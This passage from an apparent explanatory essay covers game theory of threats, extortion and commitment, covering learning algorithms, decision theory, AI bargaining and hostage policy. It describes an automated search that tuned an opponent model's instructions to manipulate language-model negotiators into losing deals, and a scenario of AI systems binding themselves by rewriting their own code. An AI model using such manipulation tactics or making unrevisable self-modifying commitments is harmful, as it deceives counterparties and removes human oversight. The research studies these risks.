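A player can also resist exploitation by learning with a different goal. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2022) compared selfish learners with learners who also care about the other player's payoff. A selfish learner tries small changes to his strategy and keeps those that raise his own payoff. The other kind of learner mostly looks for changes that bring the two payoffs closer together when they are unequal, and for changes that raise their total when they are nearly equal.

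In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 2, two selfish learners ended up cooperating in about 6% of runs and defecting in most of the others. When one learner cared about fairness and the total payoff, most pairs ended up cooperating.

The fairness-minded learner gets a selfish opponent out of mutual defection by cooperating occasionally at first, since that raises their combined payoff. It then learns to make its cooperation depend on the opponent's behaviour, which makes cooperation profitable for the opponent too. Its concern for equality keeps it from cooperating much more than the opponent does.

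This resembles the finding of Heifetz and colleagues that a visible bias can help the player who has it, but here the opponent only has to learn from the behaviour the bias produces, without seeing the bias itself. McAvoy and colleagues also let the learning rules compete. Selfish learning survived when learning rules changed about as fast as strategies. When they changed more slowly, the rule that favours fairness replaced selfish learning in many games.

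### Learning without regret

Computer scientists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret. Regret is how much more the learner could have earned by choosing the best single action in every round, assuming that the opponent's moves stayed the same. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this kind of learner can't be extorted in Press and Dyson's way. Whenever he cooperates, he gets 1 or 2 less than he would have got by defecting in that round. To keep his regret low, he has to stop cooperating almost entirely, and an extortioner then gets about 1 per round. But he protects himself only by ignoring how his behaviour affects the extortioner's. For the same reason, he would defect against tit for tat and miss out on the 3 per round he could get by cooperating.

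He has no such protection from an ordinary threat. Suppose a threatener repeatedly demands 4 and destroys 6 whenever he refuses. He loses 2 more by refusing than by complying, so he learns to comply. The threatener can bring this about without a binding device if she keeps carrying out the threat while he learns, losing 1 each time.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove a general version of this result. They call a player who plans ahead against a learner an optimiser. Under mild assumptions, an optimiser facing any no-regret learner can average at least nearly as much per round as she would get as the leader, the player who visibly commits to a strategy first. She plays the leader's strategy, adjusted slightly so that the learner has a single best response, and waits for him to find it.

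### How an optimiser can do better than a leader

The optimiser can do even better against some learners. Many popular learning algorithms are "mean-based", Deng and colleagues' term for algorithms that nearly always choose the action that would have earned the most in total so far. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains how an optimiser can manipulate such a learner in two phases. In the game below, each cell gives the optimiser's payoff and then the learner's.

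| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser plays Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimiser plays Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, but if she commits to Down, he plays Middle. He is willing to play Right only if she plays Up at least half the time, and then she averages no more than 0. The most she can get as a leader is therefore 0.

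Now suppose they play 100 rounds and she plays Up for the first 50. The learner soon settles on Left. After 50 rounds, Left would have earned a total of 5, Right 0 and Middle −50. She then switches to Down. Left now loses 1 per round, so after five rounds its total is level with Right's. Middle now earns 1 per round, but its total doesn't get back to 0 until the last round. The learner plays Right for the remaining 45 rounds, and she gets 2 each time. Over the whole game, she averages 0.9 per round.

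The learner ends with a total of about 0. He has no regret by the usual standard, because playing Middle or Right in every round would have earned him no more than 0, and playing Left in every round would have lost him 45. But in the 45 rounds when he played Right, he would have earned 45 more by playing Middle.

A stricter measure, swap regret, detects this mistake. For each action, it measures how much more the learner would have earned by switching to another action in all the rounds where he chose it. If his average swap regret goes to zero, each action he uses often is close to a best response to the optimiser's play in those rounds. She therefore can't get more from those rounds, or from the game as a whole, than she could as a leader.

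Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can't average more than the leader's payoff against a learner with no swap regret. Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection if the learner has only two actions, or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) adds that if a learner lacks low swap regret, an optimiser can get substantially more than the leader's payoff in at least one game.

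Low swap regret doesn't stop threats, because the leader's payoff in a threat game is what the threatener gets when the target gives in. It ensures only that a learner does no worse than an ordinary adaptive target.

The number of learners also matters. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that an optimiser who faces two learners may get less than the leader's payoff. That payoff is defined for followers who settle on a Nash equilibrium once they see her strategy, but learners may coordinate their actions in some other way.

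### Newer limits on safe learning

Several papers from 2026 examine what an optimiser can gain if she knows how the learner updates his choices. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that in zero-sum games, where a no-regret learner is safe in the long run, such an optimiser can still make him lose almost as much as his guarantee permits. She gains from his delay if he reacts slowly and from his overreactions if he reacts quickly. When he chooses the best speed for the length of the game, playing four times as many rounds only doubles her total gain, so her gain per round shrinks towards zero.

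*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies an optimiser who receives advice about the learner's algorithm. It notes that the optimiser can do no better than the leader's strategy against a learner with no swap regret, but may be able to do better against an ordinary no-regret learner. Knowing how a player learns can therefore help his opponents.

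In ordinary repeated games, a learner can both perform well (have low regret) and avoid being manipulated by making calibrated forecasts and choosing a best response to them. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, the opponent plays Up in 70% of the rounds for which the learner predicted a 70% chance of Up. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) finds that when players have limited budgets, calibration still prevents manipulation but no longer ensures low regret, so a learner needs a separate method for each goal.

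### Which learning programs did people exploit?

People can exploit learning programs without knowing any of this theory. In an experiment published in 2010, Peter Duersch and colleagues had people play a repeated market game over the internet, choosing how much to produce, against programs that used one of five learning rules. People learned to exploit four of these rules: choosing a best response to the opponent's last move, choosing a best response to the average of the opponent's past moves, repeating whatever had been rewarded, and adjusting by trial and error. They couldn't exploit the fifth, which imitated the more successful player.

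The quantity market described earlier shows why an imitator is harder to exploit than a program that chooses a best response. If a person keeps producing 6, the best-response program produces 3, so the person earns 18 and the program earns 9. An imitator copies the firm that earned more, so it also produces 6, the price falls to zero, and neither earns anything. If the person then cuts back to 3 while the imitator stays at 6, the imitator earns the 18. Imitation therefore removes the reason for being aggressive, even though the imitator never works out a best response.

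### Agents that can switch norms

Adapting can help artificial agents avoid breakdowns in bargaining, but it can also make them easier to exploit. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied agents that two parties train separately and then bring together. Both agents may want to cooperate but follow different ideas of fairness.

In one of their games, two agents get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option pays the first agent 4 and the second agent 1, and the other pays each agent 2. An agent trained to maximise the total chooses the first option, and one trained to avoid inequality chooses the second. If these two agents play each other and neither can change, both get 0.

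Stastny and colleagues built agents that could recognise this kind of disagreement and switch norms instead of treating it as defection. Suppose the first agent prefers the larger total and the second prefers equality, and that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either. Ignoring the rounds they need to reach agreement, the average payoffs are:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent gets | Second agent gets |
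|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Flexible | 3 | 1.5 |
| Fixed | Flexible | 4 | 1 |
| Flexible | Fixed | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 0 | 0 |

Each agent's payoffs have the same order as in Chicken. In the experiments, cooperation improved considerably when at least one agent was flexible, but a flexible agent followed the norm of a fixed opponent. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and exploitability. They write that an agent that accepts more norms fails to agree less often, but an opponent can more easily insist on the norm that the opponent prefers.

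They also tested an early method of opponent shaping, in which an agent considers how its actions will change what the other agent learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained separately with this method still cooperated. In the game with two fair options, different pairs learned different solutions during training, and agents from different pairs often failed to coordinate.

In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues trained an opponent-shaping agent on whole sequences of its opponent's learning, so that it could influence that learning over the long term. Against simple learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent discovered extortion by itself. A shaping agent can therefore extort as Press and Dyson's rigid strategy does, while still adapting to its opponent. When two such agents trained against each other, they reached outcomes that were good for both.

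### When the fixed player is the one who loses

A fixed negotiator is easy to exploit if its rule makes it concede. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained neural networks to negotiate against programs that lowered their demands on a timetable, and the networks learned to exploit these concessions. Against programs that responded to their behaviour, the networks learned to cooperate, and sometimes used threats that weren't credible to get fairer results.

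Language models can have a similar weakness. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models available in early 2026 as negotiators, without letting them learn from one game to the next. Each model had to divide 100 with an opponent. Each side had a cost of 30, so a deal left 40 in profit to share, and either side could refuse and get 0. The opponent was another language model. An automated search repeatedly rewrote the opponent's instructions and kept the versions that made the most profit.

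The researchers then had each model turn its worst games into a short list of rules for itself, and tested it again against the same opponent. The table shows average profits:

| Model | Opponent's profit before the search | Opponent's profit after the search | Model's profit after the search | Model's profit with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
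| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the two sides split the profit about evenly. Afterwards, all six models lost money on average, although they could have avoided any loss by refusing. The opponent mostly used ordinary negotiating tactics, such as creating urgency and inventing constraints.

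These models did worse than the adaptive target in the threat game. He pays because refusing would leave him worse off, whereas they accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal. A fixed rule against accepting less than their costs would have prevented these losses without ruling out any profitable deal. This kind of rigidity helps even if the opponent doesn't know about it.

With the added rules, every model made a profit, but none came close to the 20 it would have made from an even split. In these tests, the opponent hadn't had a chance to adapt to the rules. Preliminary tests against opponents that had adapted suggest that the rules usually still worked, though some models needed more rounds of training.

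## Can a player refuse threats and still adapt to everything else?

The responder who refuses any offer under 5 adapted when he chose that rule, because he compared what different rules would earn him. But suppose someone makes him a low offer anyway. If he would accept it because it pays more than refusing, nobody has reason to believe he will follow his rule. If he refuses, he knowingly makes himself worse off. Some philosophers and decision theorists argue that a good reasoner would still refuse, even without a binding device, a reputation or a taste for revenge. If they are right, a player can refuse threats and still adapt to everything else.

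### Is it rational to carry out a plan that it was rational to make?

Much of the argument among philosophers concerns nuclear deterrence. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out Gregory Kavka's case of a nuclear power that wants only to minimize total harm. Its enemy will probably attack unless the power sincerely intends to retaliate. But if the enemy attacks anyway, retaliating would only add to the harm. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains*, describes the paradox that it may be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to act on it.

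Gauthier argued in 1984 that an intention is rational if forming it gives the agent the best prospects, and that an action is rational if it carries out a rational intention. The target in the pay-4-or-lose-6 game could reason in the same way. His intention to refuse protects him from any threatener who can see it, so it is rational to form. By Gauthier's principle, he should then refuse even if a threatener misreads him and makes the threat, although refusing leaves him with 4 and paying would leave him with 6.

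Ten years later, Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, withdrew part of this argument after comparing two farming stories. In the first, a farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbour's. The neighbour will help him only if he expects help in return. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning the help. Gauthier thinks the farmer should sincerely promise to help and then keep his promise, because he will still be better off than if he had never promised.

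In the second story, the neighbour wants to stop sharing the upkeep of a lane. The farmer threatens to let the lane decay, although he would rather maintain it alone than lose it. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, so Gauthier now considers carrying it out irrational. Gauthier also thinks a rational person can't sincerely intend to do something he expects to be irrational, so a rational farmer can't sincerely make the threat.

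A single refusal fails the same test. If the threatener misreads the target, the target gets 4 by refusing. If he had never intended to refuse, he would have paid and kept 6.

The narrower view also rules out some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer gets 5 if he and his neighbour each work alone. If they help each other, he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0, for an average of 6.4. The neighbour will help only in return for an unconditional promise. The farmer knows that he won't keep the promise if he is unlucky, so he can't sincerely make it and gets only 5.

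Gauthier's solution is to judge whole policies instead of single commitments. A firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. A target who meets many threateners can justify refusing in the same way. With the payoffs in the threat game, a policy of refusing is worthwhile if it deters more than a third of the threateners.

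Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would lose the threatener more if carried out than his whole policy could gain him. A policy of refusing threats has the same limit. Suppose refusing has saved the target 4 on each of ten occasions, and he expects few more threats. A threatener then demands 4 and credibly threatens to destroy something worth 100 to the target. Refusing would leave the target 96 worse off than giving in, which is more than the 40 he has saved, so he should give in. A threatener who knows the target reasons this way can make him give in by making the threat large enough.

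MacIntosh raises a more basic objection, which Mark Vorobej had also made. The intention to retaliate serves a nuclear power's aims best only until it is attacked. Deterrence has then failed, and the best intention is not to retaliate. If the power should always act on the best intention, it should now drop the old one, and its enemy can foresee this. Gauthier answered that the power had already allowed for failure when it formed the intention, so reconsidering would count the same risk twice. MacIntosh replies that deterrence was still possible when the power formed the intention, but only the harm remains after an attack. Similarly, once someone has threatened a target, the target's best intention is to pay.

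In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2013) applies this objection to Gauthier's later theory, from 1994, and adds another. An agent might be able to have someone brainwash her into wanting revenge. Under that theory, she should do so because it would deter an attack, but she also should not, because it would give her an intention that the theory rules out.

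MacIntosh concludes that a player should change what she wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, she should come to care more about keeping her promises than about her original goals. Similarly, a target who came to care about refusing threats would refuse because he wanted to, like the biased players that Heifetz and colleagues studied. Many philosophers would call such a change bad faith, though MacIntosh argues that their view leads to contradictions. In practice, few people can change what they want whenever it would be useful.

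### Choosing a policy instead of an action

Two newer theories are meant to justify refusing threats without changing the player's aims. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, a player should follow the policy that looked best before he learned which situation he was in. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, he should consider what would happen if the theory itself recommended each option, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Under causal decision theory, the standard alternative, he should compare only what each action would bring about from now on.

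Suppose the threatener in the pay-4-or-lose-6 game predicts each target's answer and threatens only those she expects to pay. Her prediction works like the noisy signal of a target's type, and refusing is the better policy if her predictions are right more than 60% of the time.

A causal decision theorist facing her threat ignores this comparison because he can't change a prediction she has already made. He compares 6 with 4 and pays. A functional decision theorist considers what she would have predicted if his way of deciding led to refusal. She would probably have predicted the refusal and left him alone, so he refuses. His refusal usually matches her prediction, without changing the past, because both depend on how he reasons, much as two calculators show the same answer to the same sum.

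The same reasoning tells him to give way in many other cases. The test is whether the other side would still cause the harm if it had known from the start that he wouldn't give in. A boulder rolling towards a driver would be there whether or not he was the sort of person who swerves, so he should swerve. A landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying rent usually wants a tenant who will pay, so she would evict him even if she had always known that he would never pay. His refusal wouldn't prevent the eviction. The threatener in the game, however, acts only because she expects to get something.

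Criminal punishment is a harder case. A state may imprison an offender mainly to deter others, so it has a reason to punish even people it can't influence. Someone who dismissed the law as a mere threat would probably go to prison.

A threatener can also try to look like a boulder, which can't respond to anything the target does, by destroying her own ability to back down or by sending an employee who has no authority to change the terms. Defenders of these theories answer that the target should ask why the terms can't change. If someone fixed them because targets tend to give in, a policy of giving in will encourage more such demands, so he should treat this one as a threat.

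That answer requires him to know where the boulder came from. If he doesn't, he has to estimate how many threateners would have threatened him whatever he did.

Functional decision theory also lacks an important part of its mathematics. A player who will refuse has to work out what would have happened if the theory had prescribed paying, which means supposing that a fixed procedure gave an answer it doesn't give. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to do this, and that they call it the main open question. The answer may seem obvious in a simple game, but when many players reason in partly similar ways, it isn't clear which of their decisions a player should imagine changing along with his own.

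### Should a victim pay $1 to avoid ruin?

Schwarz reviewed the paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal and later published his objections. In his main example, a man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people's reactions but sometimes makes mistakes. The man is certain he will never face a similar situation again. "Of course you should pay!" Schwarz writes. People who refuse may attract fewer blackmailers, but that doesn't help a man who is already being blackmailed.

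Defenders of the theory reply that Schwarz looks only at the few refusers whom a blackmailer has misjudged, and leaves out the many whom blackmailers never approach. Schwarz accepts that it makes sense for an engineer to count both groups when deciding what kind of agent to build, but not that this makes refusing rational once the blackmail has happened. He adds that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

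However, the theory may not recommend refusing in his example. A man whose policy is to pay loses at most $1, so if ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly approaches fewer than about one refuser in a million. If she makes more mistakes than that, someone who chooses between policies should also pay. The two sides disagree over a much wider range of error rates when the demand is large compared with the harm. In the pay-4-or-lose-6 game, they give different advice whenever the threatener misjudges fewer than 40% of targets.

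Schwarz also doubts that the theory's followers do better in general, because somebody might offer them worse options than everyone else. Defenders answer that a person could just as easily punish the followers of any other theory, so a fair comparison should include only rewards and penalties for how people act. Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's standard of fairness is tailored to their own theory.

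If Schwarz were designing an agent, he would change its preferences and leave its reasoning alone. A proud man who would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than submit will refuse even if he follows causal decision theory, and a blackmailer who can see this has no reason to threaten him. Defenders object that this changes the problem instead of solving it.

The two kinds of refuser would also respond differently to someone who would have made the same demand whatever their policy was. A functional decision theorist who realises this will comply to avoid a larger loss, but a vengeful player may still refuse because he hates giving in. The vengeful player is simpler to design and perhaps easier for others to recognise, but he is less flexible.

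### Refusing only some of the time

A strict refuser loses a lot if a threatener misjudges him, or if two people honestly disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky has suggested a rule that reduces these losses. Suppose two players are dividing 10 and the responder thinks 5 each is fair. He accepts any offer of 5 or more, and accepts a lower offer with a probability just under 5 divided by what the proposer would keep.

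| Offer | Proposer would keep | Responder accepts with probability just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5/6 (83%) | Just under 5 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 5/7 (71%) | Just under 5 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 8 | 5/8 (62%) | Just under 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 5/9 (about 55%) | Just under 5 | 0.56 |

A proposer who knows the rule does best by offering 5. But if she offers 4 because she sincerely believes she deserves 6, the responder still accepts about five times in six. A responder who refused everything under 5 would always reject that offer.

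Against a real rock, which demands 9 whatever the responder does, a responder who uses the rule averages about 0.56 instead of the 1 he would get by always accepting. The rule is still worthwhile if enough of the other proposers adapt to him. Suppose they offer 5 to a responder who uses the rule and 1 to a responder who accepts anything. He then earns more by using the rule than by always accepting, as long as rocks make up less than 90% of proposers. For a responder who always refuses low offers, the limit is 80%.

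He can also randomise his response to threats, but this may not save him much. In the pay-4-or-lose-6 game, he deters the threatener only if he would pay less than 20% of the time. If she threatens him by mistake, he averages just under 4.4 at best, compared with 4 if he always refuses. If she would lose 12 by carrying out the threat, he could pay almost 75% of the time and still deter her. Randomising therefore helps him least when she would lose little by carrying out the threat. If he doesn't know how much she would lose, he can't calculate a safe probability, and only always refusing is sure to make the threat unprofitable.

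### What if the proposer can make another offer?

The rule fails if the responder treats each new offer separately. Suppose the proposer starts by offering 1 and raises her offer by 1 each time he refuses. She gets 9 if he accepts the first offer, 8 if he accepts the second, and so on, and he always accepts an offer of 5. She averages about 8.3, which leaves him with about 1.7.

He might instead refuse all later offers except an even split, but she can still exploit him. She offers 1, which he accepts about five times in nine, and offers 5 if he refuses, so she averages about 7.2. If she loses nothing by offering an even split later, she gains on average by first offering less than 5 whenever there is any chance he will accept it.

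The responder could avoid this by rejecting every low offer until he is sure that the proposer can't make another, and using the random rule only then. He could also refuse to reopen negotiations after rejecting an offer. But a buyer sometimes has a good reason to come back with better terms, such as finding that the alternatives were worse than she expected. The responder can't easily tell her from a buyer who held back her best offer as a tactic. If he refuses both, he loses some good deals, but if he listens to both, he encourages low opening offers.

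The rule also doesn't specify what is fair. If each player thinks they deserve 6, he will accept her offer of 4 less than two thirds of the time. If he revises his idea of fairness whenever negotiations fail, she can influence it by being stubborn. If he never revises it, they may keep wasting a third of what they could share.

### The threatener can choose a policy too

The argument for refusing assumes that the threatener looks at the target's policy and responds to it. But she can also choose a policy that ignores the target's. If he refuses whatever she does, she does best to leave him alone, and if she threatens whatever he does, he does best to give in. Both pairs of policies are Nash equilibria, so telling both players to choose the best policy doesn't determine which of them gets their way.

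Each side has to judge how many of its opponents will respond to its policy. In the threat game, always threatening is worthwhile if more than one target in five will give in, and always refusing is worthwhile only if it deters more than one threatener in three. If carrying out a threat lowered the threatener's payoff by 12 instead of 1, more than three targets in four would have to give in for always threatening to be worthwhile.

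A more sophisticated theory of choice doesn't remove the symmetry between the target and the threatener. The target may decide as if he were choosing his policy before he met the threatener, but she can do the same. Each would then be following a policy that looked good in advance, and he could still refuse and she could still carry out her threat. He would regret refusing only in the sense that he was unlucky.

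### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this situation rewards haste. He considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to any credible threat unless they are worried enough about their reputation. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

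An agent commits first if it commits before learning what the other has done or will do. This doesn't necessarily mean committing earlier in time, because an agent that can predict another's commitment will adapt to it even before the other makes it. Thinking for longer can therefore be a disadvantage, because the agent may discover a commitment that it then has to accept, but an agent that commits without thinking may choose badly.

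Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to resist and punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other bases its definition on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have gained. When the systems meet, their definitions conflict and they go to war.

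Definitions of a fair split can differ. Suppose two sides are dividing 10, but the second has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first side about 6.7 and the second about 3.3, so that each gets two thirds of its maximum. If the first insists on 6.7 and the second on 5, they can't agree, even though each demands only what it considers fair.

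This is the same danger as in economic models where both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands. Kokotajlo expects it to be worse for AI systems, because they could make a lasting commitment by changing their own code. An AI system might also have less reason than a person to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent still has to decide how much to learn first. He once resolved to be updateless and is now glad that he could not bind himself to it.

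One suggested remedy is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. When the delay ended, each side would confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others had decided. This could prevent some accidental clashes. But everyone would have to accept the procedure before making other commitments, and they might then race to influence the final decisions.

### Reasons why refusal might still win

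People who expect refusal to prevail usually point to differences between threateners and targets. Targets share an interest in refusing, since each refusal makes threats less worthwhile for everyone who issues them. Targets might also cooperate against a known threatener or refuse to trade with her. And a threatener who ignores her targets' policies keeps harming herself by carrying out threats that gain her nothing.

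Another reason for optimism is that people have long faced threats and have developed ideas of fairness, taboos against giving in and governments that suppress kidnapping and extortion. AI systems that learned from people might inherit some of these defences. They could also put off thinking about what hostile agents might do until they had found a good way to bargain.

Nobody has proved that these advantages are large enough. Some differences favour the threatener, who may have little to lose and can choose victims who are isolated or would suffer most. A habit that protects people from familiar threats may fail against new ones. Carrying out a failed threat is wasteful, but a policy of doing so may still benefit the threatener overall if most targets give in.

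Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic that capable agents would handle such conflicts better than people do, but he doesn't consider the problem solved. Others expect sufficiently intelligent agents to find a solution that people haven't. They may be right, but a player today can't use that expectation to choose a policy.

### Making failed threats less harmful

Players could also try to limit the damage from a failed threat without settling who should give in. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a programme for doing this. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair, and the change can reduce the harm from conflict without giving either side more bargaining power.

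The best-known example is a surrogate goal, something harmless that a player treats as if it mattered to him so that others will threaten it instead of what he values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017. Oesterheld later developed it into the more general theory of safe Pareto improvements.

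In the pay-4-or-lose-6 game, suppose the target pays half the time when threatened. He then averages 5, and the threatener averages 1.5. Now suppose he adopts a worthless token as his surrogate. She threatens to destroy the token instead of the 6, and he still pays half the time. When he refuses, she loses 1 by destroying the token, but he keeps the full 10. His average rises to 8, while hers stays at 1.5.

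This works only if he keeps giving in as often as before. Once he loses nothing by refusing, he has no reason to give in, and if she expects him to refuse, she will go back to threatening the 6. He therefore has to bind himself to treat the token as if it were valuable, or really come to value it, and she has to be able to check that he has. This is a familiar credibility problem, except that here both players may want to solve it.

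She also needs a reason to switch. Suppose she loses only 0.5 by destroying the token. She then averages 1.75 and both of them gain. But the smaller loss also makes threats worthwhile against anyone who pays more than about 11% of the time, where the threshold used to be 20%. She now threatens a target who pays 15% of the time, and his average falls from 10 to 9.4. The change is therefore safe only if it doesn't lead her to make threats she wouldn't otherwise have made, or to demand more when she does make one.

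DiGiovanni warns that the parties may not adopt such improvements even when they would all benefit. An AI system, or the people overseeing it, might first make a commitment that rules the improvements out. For example, if a target had committed to ignoring every threat against a surrogate, a threatener would have no reason to threaten the surrogate. One party might also behave in a way that removes the others' incentive to agree.

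Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study how easily the parties could find and enforce these arrangements using commitments that others can verify afterwards. For some settings, they give efficient methods for deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists. For others, they show that the problem is computationally hard, so a general method may take too long when the game is large.

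The Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop in February 2026 on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, outside participants stressed that researchers needed to clarify the concepts and test models for clearly bad behaviour. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to begin such tests, which look for actions and arguments that would prevent a model from accepting a safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni has so far given only a rough account of which actions and arguments are bad enough to count.

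## What happens when governments and organisations bind themselves not to pay?

Several governments have promised never to make concessions to hostage takers, and some have made it illegal for public bodies to pay computer criminals. In the pay-4-or-lose-6 game, a refuser is safe if the threatener knows about the refusal in advance, believes it, and would lose by carrying out the threat. Real threateners often don't meet all of these conditions, and they can usually threaten somebody else instead.

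### When does a vow never to bargain work?

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to work out when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating with terrorists. The government also chooses how much to spend on security, which makes hostages harder to take.

Suppose 60% of kidnapping attempts succeed. The kidnappers lose 3 if an attempt fails, gain 10 if the government concedes, and gain nothing if it refuses. They then gain on average only if the government concedes more than one time in five, so a vow not to concede can deter them even if they don't fully believe it.

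A vow not to concede deters kidnappers only if it removes what they want. If the publicity from holding a hostage is worth 3 to them even when the government refuses, they gain 0.6 on average from an attempt they know will bring no concession, so the vow can't deter them by itself. Better security can help. If only 40% of attempts succeed, the same kidnappers lose 0.6 on average against a government that never concedes. They would start again if they thought it would concede more than about 21% of the time.

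The government also has to keep its word when refusing would do it more harm than conceding. Suppose conceding would do it 8 units of harm, counting both the ransom and the later kidnappings it would encourage. The government will refuse if losing the hostage would do it 5 units of harm. If the loss would do it 20, perhaps because the victims are schoolchildren or a senior intelligence officer, it does better to break the vow. Kidnappers who can choose their victims will look for hostages like these. Gauthier's policy of retaliation had the same limit, since a large enough threat makes the policy worth abandoning.

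### The American policy

The United States has had a no-concessions policy since 1973. It began as President Nixon's answer to a reporter, according to *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018). Jenkins has studied hostage negotiations since 1972, mostly at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In March 1973, the Palestinian group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. A reporter asked Nixon about this demand, and he answered that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard the news and killed both Americans and a Belgian official within hours.

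When guerrillas kidnapped American diplomats in Latin America, the US government refused to join the negotiations. Its original aim was to have the local governments take responsibility for freeing the diplomats, not to deter kidnappings.

The policy is public, but a kidnapper could easily misread it. It doesn't stop families or employers from paying. The United States has let other governments make concessions to free Americans, and it exchanges prisoners with enemy forces in wartime. Even a kidnapper who understood all this could reasonably expect a company to pay for its executive.

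American governments haven't always kept to their policy of not paying, either. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran so that Iran would use its influence to free Americans held in Lebanon. The kidnappers released some hostages as the arms arrived, but they also took new ones, which gave them more to trade.

### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimated how concessions to kidnappers affected later kidnappings. They compared groups of countries that conceded more or less often, using a statistical model that allows the usual rate of kidnapping to jump at dates estimated from the data. Depending on the group of countries, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings for 2001–2013, and 26% to 57% more for 1978–2013.

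Jenkins reports how often kidnappers won concessions in their data:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries reputed to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The last two groups overlap. The differences are small. Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions more often for American hostages than for hostages from the countries reputed to pay, partly because of the Iran deal and partly because other governments made concessions on America's behalf. Even after 2001, those countries conceded only a little more than twice as often as the United States.

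The estimates may also overstate the effect of concessions. A kidnapping group that is growing stronger may both win more concessions and take more hostages, even if the concessions don't cause the extra kidnappings.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), however, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The think tank collected public information on 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. Americans were the largest group, with 225 hostages, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons, although the United States and Britain are the strictest in refusing to pay ransoms.

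Jenkins also found Americans at the top of the list over a longer period. A database of terrorist incidents lists 356 kidnapped Americans between 1970 and 2016, followed by 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans. He found no noticeable fall in kidnappings of Americans after 1973, though he notes that there might have been more without the policy.

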